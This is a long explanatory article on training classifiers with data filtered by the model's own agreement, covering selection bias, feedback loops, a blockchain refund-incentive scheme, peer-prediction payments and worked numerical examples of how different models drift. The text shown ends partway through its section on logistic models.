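# Training a model on data it already agrees with: feedback loops and selection bias in self-validated datasets

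## What does it mean for a model to train on data it already agrees with?

A self-validated dataset is a training set made up of examples chosen because the model being trained already agreed with them. Agreement is an appealing test because it takes almost no effort to check, and a reasonably good model agrees with true answers most of the time. But the test excludes the examples the model gets wrong, which are the ones that could correct it.

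Suppose a free public program sorts film reviews into positive and negative, and anyone can help train it by submitting a review with the correct label. It handles plain praise and complaint well but does badly with sarcasm. For example, it labels "Two hours I will treasure forever, especially the power cut" as positive. Someone who wanted to help would submit that line, labeled negative. But suppose each contributor instead checks the program's prediction first and submits a review only if the prediction is already correct. The dataset would then grow by thousands of correctly labeled reviews, but it would include none that the program got wrong, such as the line about the power cut. Harris and Waggoner (2019), in *Decentralized & Collaborative AI on Blockchain*, noted that their own design for a shared model could tempt contributors to submit only data the model already agrees with.

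The film program is a classifier, a model that outputs a class, in this case positive or negative. A label is the answer that goes with an example. Here x is the review, y is the label somebody has attached to it, and h is the model, so h(x) is the label the model predicts. Both y and h(x) can differ from the truth about the review, called the ground truth, which Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines as "Reality."

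The training set is the collection of labelled examples from which the model learns. Retraining means running the learning again after that collection has changed. Developers retrain some models every few months and others after every new example. The seed model is the model before the loop begins. It needs some initial training data because there is no point in selecting data that agrees with an untrained model. The test set is a separate collection that developers keep out of training and use to measure how often the model is right.

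An agreement filter is any rule or incentive that lets an example (x, y) into the training set only if h(x) = y, where h is the current model. The filter doesn't have to be programmed; in the film case, it comes from the contributors' habits. Each retraining changes h, so an example that fails in March may pass in April. A dataset is self-validated if its entries got in through such a filter. A random sample of reviews is not self-validated, even if the model gets 95% of them right, because the other 5% had the same chance of getting in.

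The filter protects the dataset only where the model is already reliable. If a review is truly negative and both the model and the contributor label it negative, the filter lets it in. If the model is right and a careless or malicious contributor has written "positive", the filter keeps out a bad label, as it is meant to. But if the model is wrong and the contributor is right, the filter keeps out a true and valuable label. If both wrongly label the review positive, the false label goes in.

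Suppose people have 1,000 reviews they could send, 900 plain and 100 sarcastic, and the model classifies 855 of the plain ones and 20 of the sarcastic ones correctly. Its accuracy is 87.5%, and the filter accepts the 875 reviews it got right. Sarcastic reviews made up 10% of the original set but make up only about 2% of the accepted set, and those 20 are the rare ones that the model happens to read correctly. The accepted data have lost coverage, which is the share of the real range of inputs, classes or groups that they still represent. If the developers now set aside some of the accepted reviews as a test set, the model that did the filtering will score 100% on it, because it already classified every one of those reviews correctly.

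Statisticians call this kind of distortion selection bias. Google, in its guide to the biases that get into datasets, uses the term for examples whose selection does not reflect how they occur in the real world. A more exact version comes from Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008), in *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory*. Pairs (x, y) come from a true distribution D, but some of them never reach the learner. A variable s records what happened to each pair: s = 1 if it got through, s = 0 if it did not. The learner therefore sees a biased distribution D′, in which the probability of a pair is

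Pr[(x, y) | s = 1].

If s has nothing to do with what is in the pair, D′ equals D and the only cost is a smaller sample. Under an agreement filter,

Pr[s = 1 | (x, y)] = 0 whenever h(x) ≠ y.

An agreement filter is an extreme case of selection bias because it gives a whole class of pairs no chance of being selected. Cortes and colleagues assume in their analysis that every pair has at least some chance.

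The economist James Heckman, who pioneered the study of selection bias in the 1970s, had two sources in mind, the statisticians who design a survey and the people who choose whether to take part in it. *Generalization Bounds and Stopping Rules for Learning with Self-Selected Data* (Rodemann and Bailie, 2025) adds a third, learning algorithms that choose their data based on what they have already learned. The film case is a hybrid, because people make every choice but all use the model's output as their criterion. However, a model that influences its own training data doesn't necessarily end up with examples it gets right. Rodemann and Bailie's list of such methods includes boosting, which is roughly the reverse of an agreement filter because each round of training fits the errors left over from the previous round.

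Retraining turns the bias into a feedback loop. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, use that term for cases in which a model's predictions affect its environment and so change the input to later rounds of training. In the film case, only the sample has to change, and people can go on writing sarcastic reviews at the same rate. This better fits a narrower term, the "ML model feedback loop", which Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) use in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* for cases where a decision determines which pairs join the training data. One of their examples is a lender that learns about repayment only from the people who got a loan. This loop would not exist if new pairs joined the data regardless of the decision.

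An agreement filter is stricter than the lender's filter. The lender learns which borrowers it wrongly trusted because their defaults go into its data, whereas the film program's training set contains none of its mistakes, in either direction.

### Who supplies the label, and who selects

A dataset that a model already agrees with can come from strangers who gave correct answers, but it can also arise in other ways. Either a person or the model may label an example, and either may decide whether to include it.

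| Arrangement | Who supplies the label | Who or what selects | Faults to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor selection | People who know the true answer | The same people, who submit only what the model gets right | Missing examples |
| Self-training | The model | The model's confidence | Missing examples and wrong labels |
| Filtered generation | The model, which generates the input too | A verifier | Missing examples and wrong labels |
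| Suggested labels | The model proposes, a user confirms or corrects | The user, sometimes with other users' votes | Wrong labels, and missing examples where users skip the hard cases |

In self-training, a developer first trains a classifier on a small labelled set, then runs it on a large set of unlabelled examples (Amini, Feofanov and colleagues, *Self-Training*, 2022). Where the classifier's confidence clears a threshold, its prediction becomes the example's label, called a pseudo-label. The developer trains a new classifier on the original labels and the pseudo-labels together, and repeats the cycle until no unlabelled examples remain or none of them clears the threshold. Each pseudo-label y is h(x) by construction, so the condition h(x) = y always holds, and only the confidence threshold filters the data. Without the threshold, Amini and colleagues point out, the classifier would label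 every example in the first round, and the retrained classifier would perform just as the old one did.

A generative model can produce both the input and the label, such as a review with its verdict or a maths problem with its solution. A verifier then has to separate the good candidates from the bad. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a cycle of generating, verifying and retraining, in which a human or machine verifier gives a yes or no on each candidate.

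Whether the result counts as self-validated depends on the verifier. Yi and colleagues have an external one in mind, and their mathematics shows how close even that comes to a test of agreement. In their simplest setting the labels are numbers, and a model is a list of weights that turns an input x into a predicted number. The verifier has weights of its own, θ_c, and accepts a pair (x, y) if

|y − xᵀθ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c.

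The left side is the gap between the label and the value predicted by the verifier's weights, θ_c. The right side is the tolerance. A smaller r makes the verifier stricter, and σ_c allows for ordinary noise. The verifier therefore accepts any label close enough to its own prediction. If θ_c is replaced with the weights of the model being trained, the rule becomes an agreement filter that allows small disagreements.

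With suggested labels, a person comes back in. Pl@ntNet, a plant-identification app that began in French research institutes, works this way. A user photographs a plant and the model returns a list of likely species. The user then accepts the prediction or proposes another species, as Lefort, Affouard and colleagues (2024) explain in *Cooperative learning of Pl@ntNet's Artificial Intelligence algorithm*, and other users can vote as well. Observations that gather enough trusted votes go into the data for training later models. The public collection now holds 30 million observations, according to Bourel, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *Pl@ntNet machine-to-machine identification service with Pl@ntNet API*, and the first label on each came either from the model or from the user's own choice. (Lefort and colleagues call a user "self-validating" when that person's vote is enough on its own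 to make an observation valid. This has nothing to do with self-validated datasets.)

This set-up doesn't force agreement. When a user rejects a suggestion, the data can gain a pair with h(x) ≠ y, which an agreement filter would exclude. But users may accept suggestions too easily. Google's guide lists automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated system's output whatever its error rate. *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) links this bias to training by noting that annotators who accept erroneous suggestions may reinforce the model's predictions. If every user always pressed "confirm", the model would be training on its own predictions, as in self-training.

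### Missing examples and wrong labels

Of the 1,000 film reviews, contributor selection keeps 875, all with true labels, and leaves out 125. If the model labelled the reviews itself, 700 might clear its confidence threshold, including 50 sarcastic ones that it marks as positive. Losing the other 300 is the same kind of loss as before, but the 50 wrong labels add a different problem, because they teach the model that sarcastic praise is praise and no person had the chance to object. A higher threshold would probably reduce the number of wrong labels, but Amini and colleagues regard some as inherent to any self-training algorithm. They add that a very high threshold relies heavily on the model's confidence, which may be inaccurate if the original labelled set was small.

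Suggested labels give a more mixed result. Suppose users see a suggested label on all 1,000 reviews, 125 of the suggestions are wrong, and users correct 100 of those. The dataset then contains 25 false labels, but also 100 corrections, which contributor selection would leave out. How self-validated such a dataset is depends on how often users reject the suggestions.

Filtered generation can fail in two ways. The verifier may accept a false label, or the generator may rarely write sarcastic reviews, leaving even a perfect verifier with few to accept.

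Missing examples are much harder to notice than wrong labels. An auditor can find a wrong label by checking the dataset row by row, but could read all 875 contributed reviews and find nothing to correct. Noticing that sarcastic reviews are missing requires some idea of how common sarcasm is among real reviews. A wrong label also trains the model toward the wrong answer, whereas a missing example contributes nothing to training.

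Contributor selection keeps false labels out only if contributors know the true answer and report it, and the filter checks neither. A false label passes if it matches the model's mistake, so a contributor who submits the line about the power cut marked "positive" will get it in. The labels stay true only as long as contributors care more about being right than about matching the model.

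## Why would contributors submit only what the model already gets right?

Contributors have a financial reason to submit only examples the model already gets right if they pay a deposit with each example and get it back only when the model agrees with their label. Harris and Waggoner proposed such a rule for a model that anyone could use for free and help train. Their model runs on the Ethereum blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain jointly. A smart contract, a program on the blockchain that can hold and pay out money, stores the data, updates the model and handles the deposits.

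An open model needs a defence against junk data. One option is to pay contributors according to how much they improve the model's score on a test set, but somebody has to supply the test set and the prize money. For cases where nobody will, Harris and Waggoner designed self-assessment, a scheme in which the model itself checks the new data.

### The refund rule

Self-assessment has five steps:

1. The creator publishes a seed model, h, that already classifies examples with acceptable accuracy.
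2. A contributor submits an example x with a label y and pays a deposit, d. The contract stores the example and updates the model.
3. The contributor waits for a time t. Harris and Waggoner suggest at least a week, so that anyone who disagrees with the label has time to submit the same x with a different one.
4. The contributor asks for the deposit back. If h(x) = y at that moment, the contract returns all of d, counts the example as good and adds one to the contributor's tally of refunds.
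5. If h(x) ≠ y, the contract treats the example as bad, and other contributors who have at least one refund can each claim part of d.

The refund rule is the test in step 4, which uses the model as it stands after the wait. Other people's data may have changed the model by then.

Harris and Waggoner compare the process to Wikipedia, where other users usually fix a bad edit quickly. The process works as intended when the model already gets the answer right. Suppose a vandal submits "A dull, lifeless mess" to the film program as a positive review. The program will probably go on labelling the line as negative, especially if other people submit it with the correct label, and the vandal will lose the deposit.

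Suppose an honest contributor submits the line about the power cut, correctly labelled negative. Unless the model learns to classify the line as negative during the wait, the contributor gets no refund and other contributors can claim the money. They need only show that the model predicts a different label, even if the submitted label is correct. Anyone who has already received a refund can therefore make money by searching the public data for corrections that the model hasn't learned.

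Harris and Waggoner saw part of this problem. Under the heading "Biasing the Model", they warn about contributors who submit only data that agrees with the model, and they respond briefly. They note that contributors still have to pay a transaction fee, that the designer should choose the model and training method carefully, and that the contract could reject data that duplicates or closely resembles earlier submissions. They don't work out how strong the temptation is, but their rules are detailed enough to make that possible.

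### What a correction costs

Let f be the transaction fee and p the probability that the model agrees with the submitted label at refund time. If disagreement means losing the whole deposit, the expected cost of a contribution is

f + d × (1 − p).

The truth of a label affects a contributor's expected cost only through p, the chance of getting the deposit back. Suppose the deposit is 50 units. For a plain review that the model already classifies correctly, p might be 0.95, so the expected loss is 2.5 units plus the fee. A sarcastic review that the model gets wrong is a more useful example, but its p might be 0.30, allowing for some chance that the model learns to classify it correctly in time. The expected loss is then 35 units plus the fee, or 14 times as much before the fee.

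A transaction fee does little about this. It makes every submission more expensive, which may reduce the number of submissions, but it doesn't change the 32.5-unit gap between the two reviews. A larger deposit widens the gap. Harris and Waggoner suggest raising the deposit when updates arrive in quick succession, to deter spam and keep the model stable. If that doubled the deposit to 100 units, the gap would double to 65.

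The formula somewhat overstates the risk. Each claimant can take only a share of a forfeited deposit, and after a longer wait anyone can collect what remains, so the original contributor may recover some of it.

A bigger uncertainty is how fast the model learns. If one correction were enough to change its prediction, p would be close to 1 for corrections too, and contributors would have little reason to avoid them. But a single false label could also change such a model, and Harris and Waggoner warn that vandals could then collect refunds before anyone corrected their labels. A less sensitive model needs several similar examples before it learns a new use. The first person to submit a sarcastic review is then betting that others, who face much the same bet, will submit more of them before the refund date.

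Agreement alone doesn't make anyone money. Even the plain review costs 2.5 units plus a fee on average. Microsoft, where Harris worked on the project, acknowledges in the FAQ for *Sharing Updatable Models (SUM) on Blockchain*, the framework's later name, that contributors to the self-assessment scheme can reclaim their deposits but cannot profit if nobody submits bad data.

The profit comes from other people's forfeited deposits, and a contributor's share of those grows with every refund. If n(c) is the number of refunds that contributor c has received, someone who reports a bad example with deposit d gets a reward proportional to

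d × n(c) / (total refunds of all contributors).

Harris and Waggoner included this rule to stop people from using a second account to take back their own forfeited deposits. It also gives contributors a reason to collect refunds on easy examples. Suppose contributors have 1,000 refunds between them and can soon claim forfeited deposits worth 1,000 units. To someone with only a few refunds, one more is worth about 1 unit. Submitting a review with p = 0.95 costs 2.5 units on average, which is more than the refund is worth. At p = 0.99 the expected loss falls to 0.5, which leaves a profit of about 0.49 units if the fee is negligible. A contributor who wants to make money should therefore choose the examples that the model is most likely to keep getting right.

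But this strategy works only if other people keep losing their deposits. Without vandals or failed corrections, the only people with a reason to contribute are those who want a better model, and some of them may accept a loss to fix its mistakes. The amount of selection bias in the data would therefore depend a good deal on who contributes.

Two other features of the design favour agreement. Harris and Waggoner suggest that the wait could depend on the model's confidence:

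t ∝ 1 / P(h(x) = y).

The reason given for the shorter wait is that a prediction is unlikely to change if the model is already confident in it. But a contributor whose label the model rates at 0.30 would have their deposit tied up for more than three times as long as one whose label it rates at 0.95. If the wait were a week for a label rated at 1, it would be about 23 days at 0.30 and a little over 7 days at 0.95.

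The transaction fee is also lower for agreeing data if the model is a perceptron, a simple classifier that adds up a weight for each feature of an example, such as each word in a review. A perceptron changes its weights only when it gets an example wrong. Ethereum charges for computation in units called gas, and in Harris and Waggoner's test a 15-word example used 177,693 gas if the model agreed with the label and 249,037 if it did not. At May 2019 prices, the fees were 19 cents and 26 cents. The seven-cent difference is unlikely to sway many people, but Harris and Waggoner offered the fee as a partial deterrent to submitting data the model already agrees with, and it was about 29% lower for that data.

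### What the simulations tested

Harris and Waggoner tested self-assessment in a simulation with IMDB film reviews. They trained a perceptron on 8% of the 25,000 training reviews, using the presence or absence of 1,000 common words as features. Two simulated agents, one honest and one malicious, each representing many contributors, then submitted the rest. The malicious agent was willing to spend about twice as much on deposits as the honest one but submitted only about a sixth as often. The model stayed accurate and the honest agent made a profit.

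*Analysis of Models for Decentralized and Collaborative AI on Blockchain* (Harris, 2020) extended the test to three models and three datasets. Besides the perceptron, it used a naive Bayes classifier, which counts how often each feature occurs in each class, and a nearest centroid classifier, which compares an example with the average of each class. The tasks were to judge whether a film review was positive, whether a news article was reliable, and whether someone wearing a fitness tracker was running or cycling.

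Each simulation began with a model trained on 10% of the training data, and the agents submitted every remaining example once. Both started with 10,000 units of money. They could claim a refund or report bad data after one day, and after nine days either of them could take whatever was left of a deposit. Harris gave them the following habits:

| | "Good" agent | "Bad" agent |
|---|---|---|
| Share of labels that are wrong | 0.01% | 100% |
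| Average time between updates | 10 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Average maximum deposit | 50 | 100 |
| Chance of submitting | The model's accuracy in per cent, plus 15 points | 100% |

The good agent made money and the bad agent lost money in all nine combinations of model and dataset. Accuracy mostly did not decline. On the fake-news data, naive Bayes finished with higher accuracy than the baseline Harris got by training it on all the data. The exception was the perceptron, whose accuracy on the fitness data fell sharply several times before recovering. Harris suggests that correct data may have reinforced the perceptron less than the other models because it doesn't update when its prediction already matches the label.

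This is decent evidence that the scheme can withstand a malicious contributor who is outnumbered. It is almost no evidence about the contributors in Harris and Waggoner's warning, because neither agent behaved like them. The good agent checked the model's overall accuracy before submitting, and always submitted if it was 85% or higher. It never checked whether the model agreed with the particular example, so it also submitted examples the model got wrong. The simulations therefore assumed a supply of honest corrections, which the refund rule may discourage.

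A refund is weak evidence that a label is true. Harris observed that when the bad agent corrupted the model, the model stopped agreeing with some of the good agent's correct contributions, so the bad agent could report them as bad and take part of the deposits. The good agent limited its losses by submitting less when accuracy was low. Harris also points out that if a model memorised its training data, everyone would get a refund, as long as nobody submitted the same example with different labels.

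The warning would be easy to test because Microsoft published the simulation code with instructions for setting up new agents. A researcher could add an agent that looks up h(x) and submits an example only if the answer matches y. The important measurement would be accuracy on the kinds of examples this agent leaves out. Microsoft's project page lists only the 2019 and 2020 papers, and neither includes such a test.

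*Enhancing Web Spam Detection through a Blockchain-Enabled Crowdsourcing Mechanism* (Kader, Kang and Seneviratne, 2024) draws on the 2019 design but replaces its refund rule with payment for labelled websites that raise a spam detector's accuracy. Its simulation includes good contributors, bad ones who flip every label, and someone who keeps resubmitting the same useful example. Like the 2019 design, it leaves out contributors who send only websites that the detector already classifies correctly. The results also can't show how people respond to the refund rule, because this system doesn't use it.

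### Paying people to agree

More evidence comes from the related problem of how to pay people for answers that nobody can check. The simplest method is output agreement, which *Peer Truth Serum* (2017) defines as paying a fixed amount C if a person's report equals another person's, and nothing otherwise. The refund rule has the same form, except that the model replaces the other person and the reward is the contributor's own money back.

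Five years before the blockchain paper, Waggoner and Chen (2014) studied what people reveal under such payments in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*. They discuss the ESP Game, which produced labels for more than 100 million images. Two players see the same picture and score points when they type the same word. A player who recognises a woodcock may type "bird", because the other player may not know what a woodcock is. In an equilibrium, neither player gains by changing strategy alone. Waggoner and Chen prove that the game has an equilibrium in which both players give the best answer based on their common knowledge, which keeps anything only one of them knows out of the data.

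In one of their examples, both players even give an answer they know to be wrong. Each player must say whether the answer is A or B, and each earns 1 if their answers match. Three situations are possible, with probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. A is correct in the first, and B in the second and third. Player 1 can recognise the first situation but cannot tell the second from the third. Player 2 can recognise the third but cannot tell the first from the second.

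Suppose player 2 starts by answering honestly, saying B in the third situation and A in the other two, where A is slightly more likely to be correct. When player 1 knows that the answer is B, there is a 58% chance that they are in the second situation, where player 2 will say A. Player 1 therefore does better by saying A as well, and ends up saying A every time. Player 2's best response is then to say A every time too, even in the third situation, where both players know that the answer is B.

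Players of these games have to guess what the other person will say, but contributors to a public model can look up the model's answer for free before they submit anything. They still have to guess whether that answer will change.

Output agreement can reward honesty under some conditions. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) gives the condition for questions with two possible answers, high (H) and low (L):

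Pr[H | H] > Pr[L | H] and Pr[L | L] > Pr[H | L].

Here Pr[L | H] is the probability that the other person saw L, given that you saw H. The condition requires that whatever you see is also what the other person most likely saw. The film program meets a similar condition on plain reviews, where it agreed with the true label 95% of the time. On sarcastic reviews it agreed only 20% of the time, so someone who recognises the sarcasm should expect the program to get it wrong. Honest labels therefore earn the most on plain reviews, which the program already usually gets right.

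Unlike players of the ESP Game, contributors under the refund rule can also choose which examples to label. A player who sees a woodcock has to type something about that picture, but a contributor can ignore the woodcock and submit a pigeon. Even honest contributors can therefore respond to the incentive by choosing easier examples.

People respond to payments for agreement, at least when they have time to learn. *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested peer prediction, a more elaborate scheme of the same kind, on workers from the online labour market Mechanical Turk. Peer prediction sets the payments so that honesty is a player's best strategy if everyone else is honest. Each player secretly received either M&M's or gummy bears and told a clown which one it was. The clown paid each player according to how their claim compared with other players' claims.

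In the first version, three players played 20 rounds together. Each would earn an average of $0.91 per round if everyone told the truth, but $1.50 if everyone always claimed to have M&M's. The share of games in which all the players had settled on M&M's rose from 8% to about 46%, while only about 5% of games ended with everyone telling the truth. Gao and colleagues then tried payments that made unanimous answers unstable or unprofitable. This largely stopped players from agreeing on a single answer, but none of those games settled on the truth. When they paid people a flat $0.90 whatever they said, two thirds told the truth in every round.

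This result may not carry over to a shared model. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, notes that the game was very easy to exploit and that players had many rounds to coordinate. Telling the truth also took no effort, which favoured flat pay. If an answer were hard to work out, people who earned the same either way might not bother. Lehmann also reviews more than 25 payment schemes and finds that the evidence on whether they make people more truthful is limited and generally weak.

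In a more encouraging experiment that Lehmann also describes, Karger and colleagues (2021) told some of their 1,284 participants that they would earn the most by predicting what a group of proven forecasters had said. These people forecast more accurately than those with no such incentive, and about as accurately as people whose pay depended on the real outcomes. Lehmann suggests that they may have trusted the experts' forecasts more than their own beliefs, in which case trying to match the experts meant trying to find the truth. A contributor who is unsure about a review might trust a good model in the same way, but one who can see that the model has missed a joke has no reason to.

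The theoretical work closest to the refund rule is Liu and Chen's *Machine-Learning Aided Peer Prediction*, which also uses a classifier in place of the other person. Liu and Chen train the classifier on the workers' own labels, with methods that allow for errors in those labels, and compare each worker's answer with its prediction. According to *Data Pricing in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2021), the equilibrium that pays workers the most is the one in which they make an effort to find the true label, provided that the classifier does better than random guessing.

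So checking people against a model need not reward conformity. But in the labelling schemes this survey covers, the buyer assigns the tasks, so workers cannot skip the examples the classifier gets wrong. The film program also meets the assumption about accuracy only overall, not on sarcasm. *Incentives for Federated Learning* (2020) notes that peer prediction does not always reward accuracy. It proves that the more accurate of two classifiers earns more under certain conditions. One condition is that, given the true label, its predictions are independent of those of the classifier used to score it. A contributor who looks up the model's answer before deciding what to submit breaks that kind of independence.

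## What does a model learn from examples it already classifies correctly?

When models train only on examples they already classify correctly, some do not change, while others assign higher confidence to all their answers, including the wrong ones. The outcome depends on the learning rule, the procedure that updates the model from examples.

### The accepted distribution

Let p(x, y) be the probability of a pair in the real world, and let a be the model's accuracy, the share of real pairs for which h(x) = y. If contributors submit every pair that agrees with the model and nothing else, the accepted pairs follow the distribution

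q(x, y) = p(x, y) / a if h(x) = y, and 0 otherwise.

Dividing by a makes the probabilities add up to 1. Since h makes no errors on q, an algorithm that searches for the model with the fewest errors on the accepted data can stop at h.

The filter also changes how common each kind of input is. If a(x) is the model's accuracy on inputs like x, then

q(x) = p(x) × a(x) / a.

Given the film program's accuracies, plain reviews appear in the accepted data at 1.09 times their real frequency (0.95 / 0.875), and sarcastic reviews at 0.23 times theirs (0.20 / 0.875).

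Keeping only examples that the model classifies correctly also removes one of the labels from inputs that could have either. A delighted person and an annoyed one can both write "Not what I expected", so the line appears with both labels in real data. In the accepted data, it appears only with the label the model predicts. If the line is positive 70% of the time in real data, it is always positive or always negative in the accepted data, depending on the model's prediction.

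### Why reweighting does not help

The usual repair for a biased sample is importance weighting, which makes an example count for more if examples like it had a low chance of getting in. If students are half as likely as other people to answer a survey, each student's answer can count twice. Cortes and colleagues give the weight as

w(x, y) = Pr[s = 1] / Pr[s = 1 | (x, y)],

which is the overall chance of selection divided by the chance for that particular pair. They show that with exact weights the expected error on the biased sample equals the error on the true distribution, provided that every pair had some chance of selection.

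This formula doesn't work with an agreement filter. Every accepted pair was certain to get in, so in the film example they all have the same weight, 0.875, and reweighting changes nothing. The missing pairs had no chance of getting in, so calculating their weights would mean dividing by zero, and the data contain no examples to apply those weights to. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) illustrates the problem with a sample that contains no women, which can't be corrected by counting some of the men several times.

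Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023) proved a general version of this in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*. If the real world contains cases that the training data cannot contain, the weighted training loss is lower than the true loss for every possible model, because the missing cases add to the true loss but not to the training loss. How much this matters depends on which cases are missing. In their example, red and blue points fill four squares, and the training data cover only the two on the left. Importance weighting does well under one arrangement of the squares, where a boundary learned on the left also works on the right, but fails completely under another.

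A developer could try a cruder correction that uses only the inputs. Unlabelled reviews are easy to collect, and the developer could use them to estimate that sarcasm makes up 10% of real reviews but only about 2% of the accepted ones. Counting each accepted sarcastic review about 4.4 times would bring the share back to 10%. But the 20 sarcastic reviews in the accepted data are the ones the model already classifies correctly, and giving them more weight doesn't make them more like the other 80.

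This correction fails because it assumes that selection depends only on the input. Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, distinguishes four cases. If selection depends on neither the input x nor the label y, the sample is unbiased. If it depends on x alone or on y alone, there are known corrections. An agreement filter selects on x and y together, and for that case Zadrozny writes that "we cannot hope to learn a mapping from features to labels" without additional variables that explain the selection and are recorded for the rejected examples too.

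With only two classes, a complete log of rejected examples would let the developers recover every missing example and its label. If they knew that someone had withheld a review because the program labelled it positive, they could work out that the person considered it negative. But nobody has that log on a public blockchain. A prediction writes no data to the blockchain, as Harris notes, so a contributor who looks up an answer and decides not to submit leaves no trace there.

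Heckman's correction, from 1979, was designed for selection that depends on the outcome. It uses one equation for whether an observation enters the sample and another for the outcome itself. Howe (2026), in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, which applies the method to neural networks, gives the average outcome among the selected observations as

E[y | x, w, s = 1] = f(x) + ρσλ.

Here f(x) is the true average for input x, w is the set of variables that influence selection, and σ measures the random variation in the outcome. ρ is the correlation between the unobserved influences on selection and those on the outcome, and the factor λ grows as the chance of selection falls. If ρ is zero, there is no bias. Otherwise the method estimates the product ρσλ and removes it.

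Howe tested this on artificial data with ρ = 0.9, looking at the regions where few points had been selected. Each model gave a range that should have contained the outcome 90% of the time. The ranges from an ordinary group of neural networks contained it 64.4% of the time. Importance weighting with exactly correct selection probabilities reduced this to 43.1%, because it gave extra weight to the few points from those regions, and those points were the most unusual. The 20 sarcastic reviews would cause the same problem. Heckman's method reached 88.9%, but only with an instrument, a variable that affects selection but not the outcome. Without one, the same version reached 40.3%.

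An agreement filter is a harder case than Howe's experiment because it gives disagreeing pairs no chance of selection, whereas points in the experiment had roughly a 5% to 95% chance, depending on the region. The filter also provides no instrument, because selection depends only on agreement. Accepting some examples at random would solve both problems, but if the random share were very small, a few examples would dominate the training. If one disagreeing pair in 1,000 got through, for example, it would have to count 1,000 times as much as an agreeing pair. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) notes that weighting errors can become excessively large when selection bias is strong.

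### How different models respond

Some classifiers can still learn well when the selection of training examples depends only on the input. Zadrozny shows that logistic regression, which estimates the probability of each label given the input, overcomes this bias as the sample grows. Naive Bayes doesn't, because its estimates also depend on how common different inputs are. In a test on census records, people under 30 were nine times as likely to enter the training set as older people. As the training set grew, the error rate of logistic regression approached its rate on unbiased data, while the error rate of naive Bayes rose.

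An agreement filter removes logistic regression's protection against selection bias. The method relies on each label having the same probability, given the input, inside the sample as outside it. The filter keeps only examples whose label matches the model's prediction, so inside the sample that probability is always 0 or 1.

**Perceptrons.** A perceptron that updates after each example doesn't learn anything from agreeing data. Its rule, with the two labels written as 0 and 1, is

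new weights = old weights + (y − h(x)) × x.

The bracket is zero for every agreeing example, so the film program could accept a million of them without changing its weights. Harris considers this rule an advantage because it should help the perceptron avoid overfitting, or learning its training examples too specifically. But it also means that the dataset can keep growing without changing the model.

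A perceptron that instead starts from scratch on the stored data will adjust its weights until it classifies all the accepted examples correctly. Its new boundary may differ from the old one, so its answers on the missing examples may also change, but nothing in the accepted data makes them more likely to improve than to get worse.

Some training methods for language models have a similar blind spot. Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?*, discuss a method in which a model writes several answers to each problem and learns from how each answer's reward compares with the group's average. If all the answers earn the same reward, the problem produces no learning signal. For a problem that the model solves with probability p, the chance that a group of G answers has mixed results is

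1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

If the model answers a problem eight times, the chance of getting both correct and incorrect answers is about 99% for a problem it solves half the time and about 8% for one it solves 99% of the time. Wang and colleagues therefore want to screen out problems the model always solves or always fails, using a predictor that needs little compute, before the model attempts them. An agreement filter would instead fill the training set with problems the model has already mastered.

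A counting model does change, and it can become more certain of a wrong answer. Suppose a model predicts whether a review that calls a film "wicked" is positive by counting how often such reviews have been positive or negative. In reality 70% are positive, but the seed data happened to contain 6 negative and 4 positive, so the model predicts negative. Of 100 new reviews with the word, about 70 are positive, but the filter accepts only the 30 or so negative ones.

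| | No | Yes | Model's estimate of yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed data | 6 | 4 | 40% |
| After 100 new cases, unfiltered | 36 | 74 | 67% |
| After 100 new cases, filtered | 36 | 4 | 10% |

Without the filter, about five new reviews would even the counts, and the model would soon switch to the right answer. The filter makes that switch impossible, because every accepted review adds to the existing majority. The model's answer is still wrong, but its confidence in that answer has risen from 60% to 90%, and would reach almost 99% after 1,000 new cases.

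Sampling errors in a small seed set therefore become permanent. If 70% of all reviews containing a word are positive, a random sample of ten of them will include four or fewer positive ones about 5% of the time. A model that tracks 1,000 such words would start with the wrong majority on about 47 of them, and the filter would keep it from correcting any.

Even a seed set with the correct majority leads to overconfidence. If the seed had contained 6 positive and 4 negative reviews, the filter would have accepted the 70 positive reviews, and the model's estimate would have risen to 95%. The model would predict the right label, but its estimate would no longer reflect how ambiguous the word is. A naive Bayes classifier combines many counts like these, so other words in a review could sometimes change its prediction and let a "wicked" review with a positive label through the filter. The drift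 would then be slower and less regular.

A nearest centroid classifier can miss a whole group. Suppose each example is a single number. In class A, a large group with 75% of the members is spread evenly between 0 and 8, and a small group with the other 25% lies between 12 and 13. Class B is spread evenly between 16 and 24. The model averages each class and puts its boundary halfway between the two averages.

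With all the data, the average of class A is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 12.5 = 6.125, and the average of class B is 20. The boundary is at 13.06, which puts every example on the correct side.

If the seed data contains no examples from the small group, the averages are 4 and 20, and the boundary is at 12. The model puts everything between 12 and 13 in class B, so the filter rejects correctly labeled examples from the small group. The accepted examples of class A all come from the large group and still average 4. The boundary therefore stays at 12 however much data arrives, and the model keeps misclassifying a quarter of class A.

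The model would escape this trap if the seed boundary had been at 12.1 instead and every retraining used a large new batch of accepted data. The filter would accept the few members of the small group between 12 and 12.1, which would raise the average of class A and move the boundary to 12.13. The next batch would then include a few more members of the group. The boundary would pass 13 on the thirteenth retraining, and the model would then classify everything correctly.

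A model that already classifies part of a group correctly can sometimes learn the rest from data it agrees with. This works only if the accepted examples move the boundary towards the rejected ones, as they do here because the small group is a continuous block. The film program classifies 20 of the 100 sarcastic reviews correctly, so it may have a starting point. But if those 20 contain an obvious clue, such as "worst film ever", learning from them may not help it classify "Two hours I will treasure forever, especially the power cut" correctly.

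### Why confidence keeps rising

Logistic models do learn from examples they already classify correctly. Such a model adds up weighted features, as a perceptron does, and turns the total z into a probability:

P(positive) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

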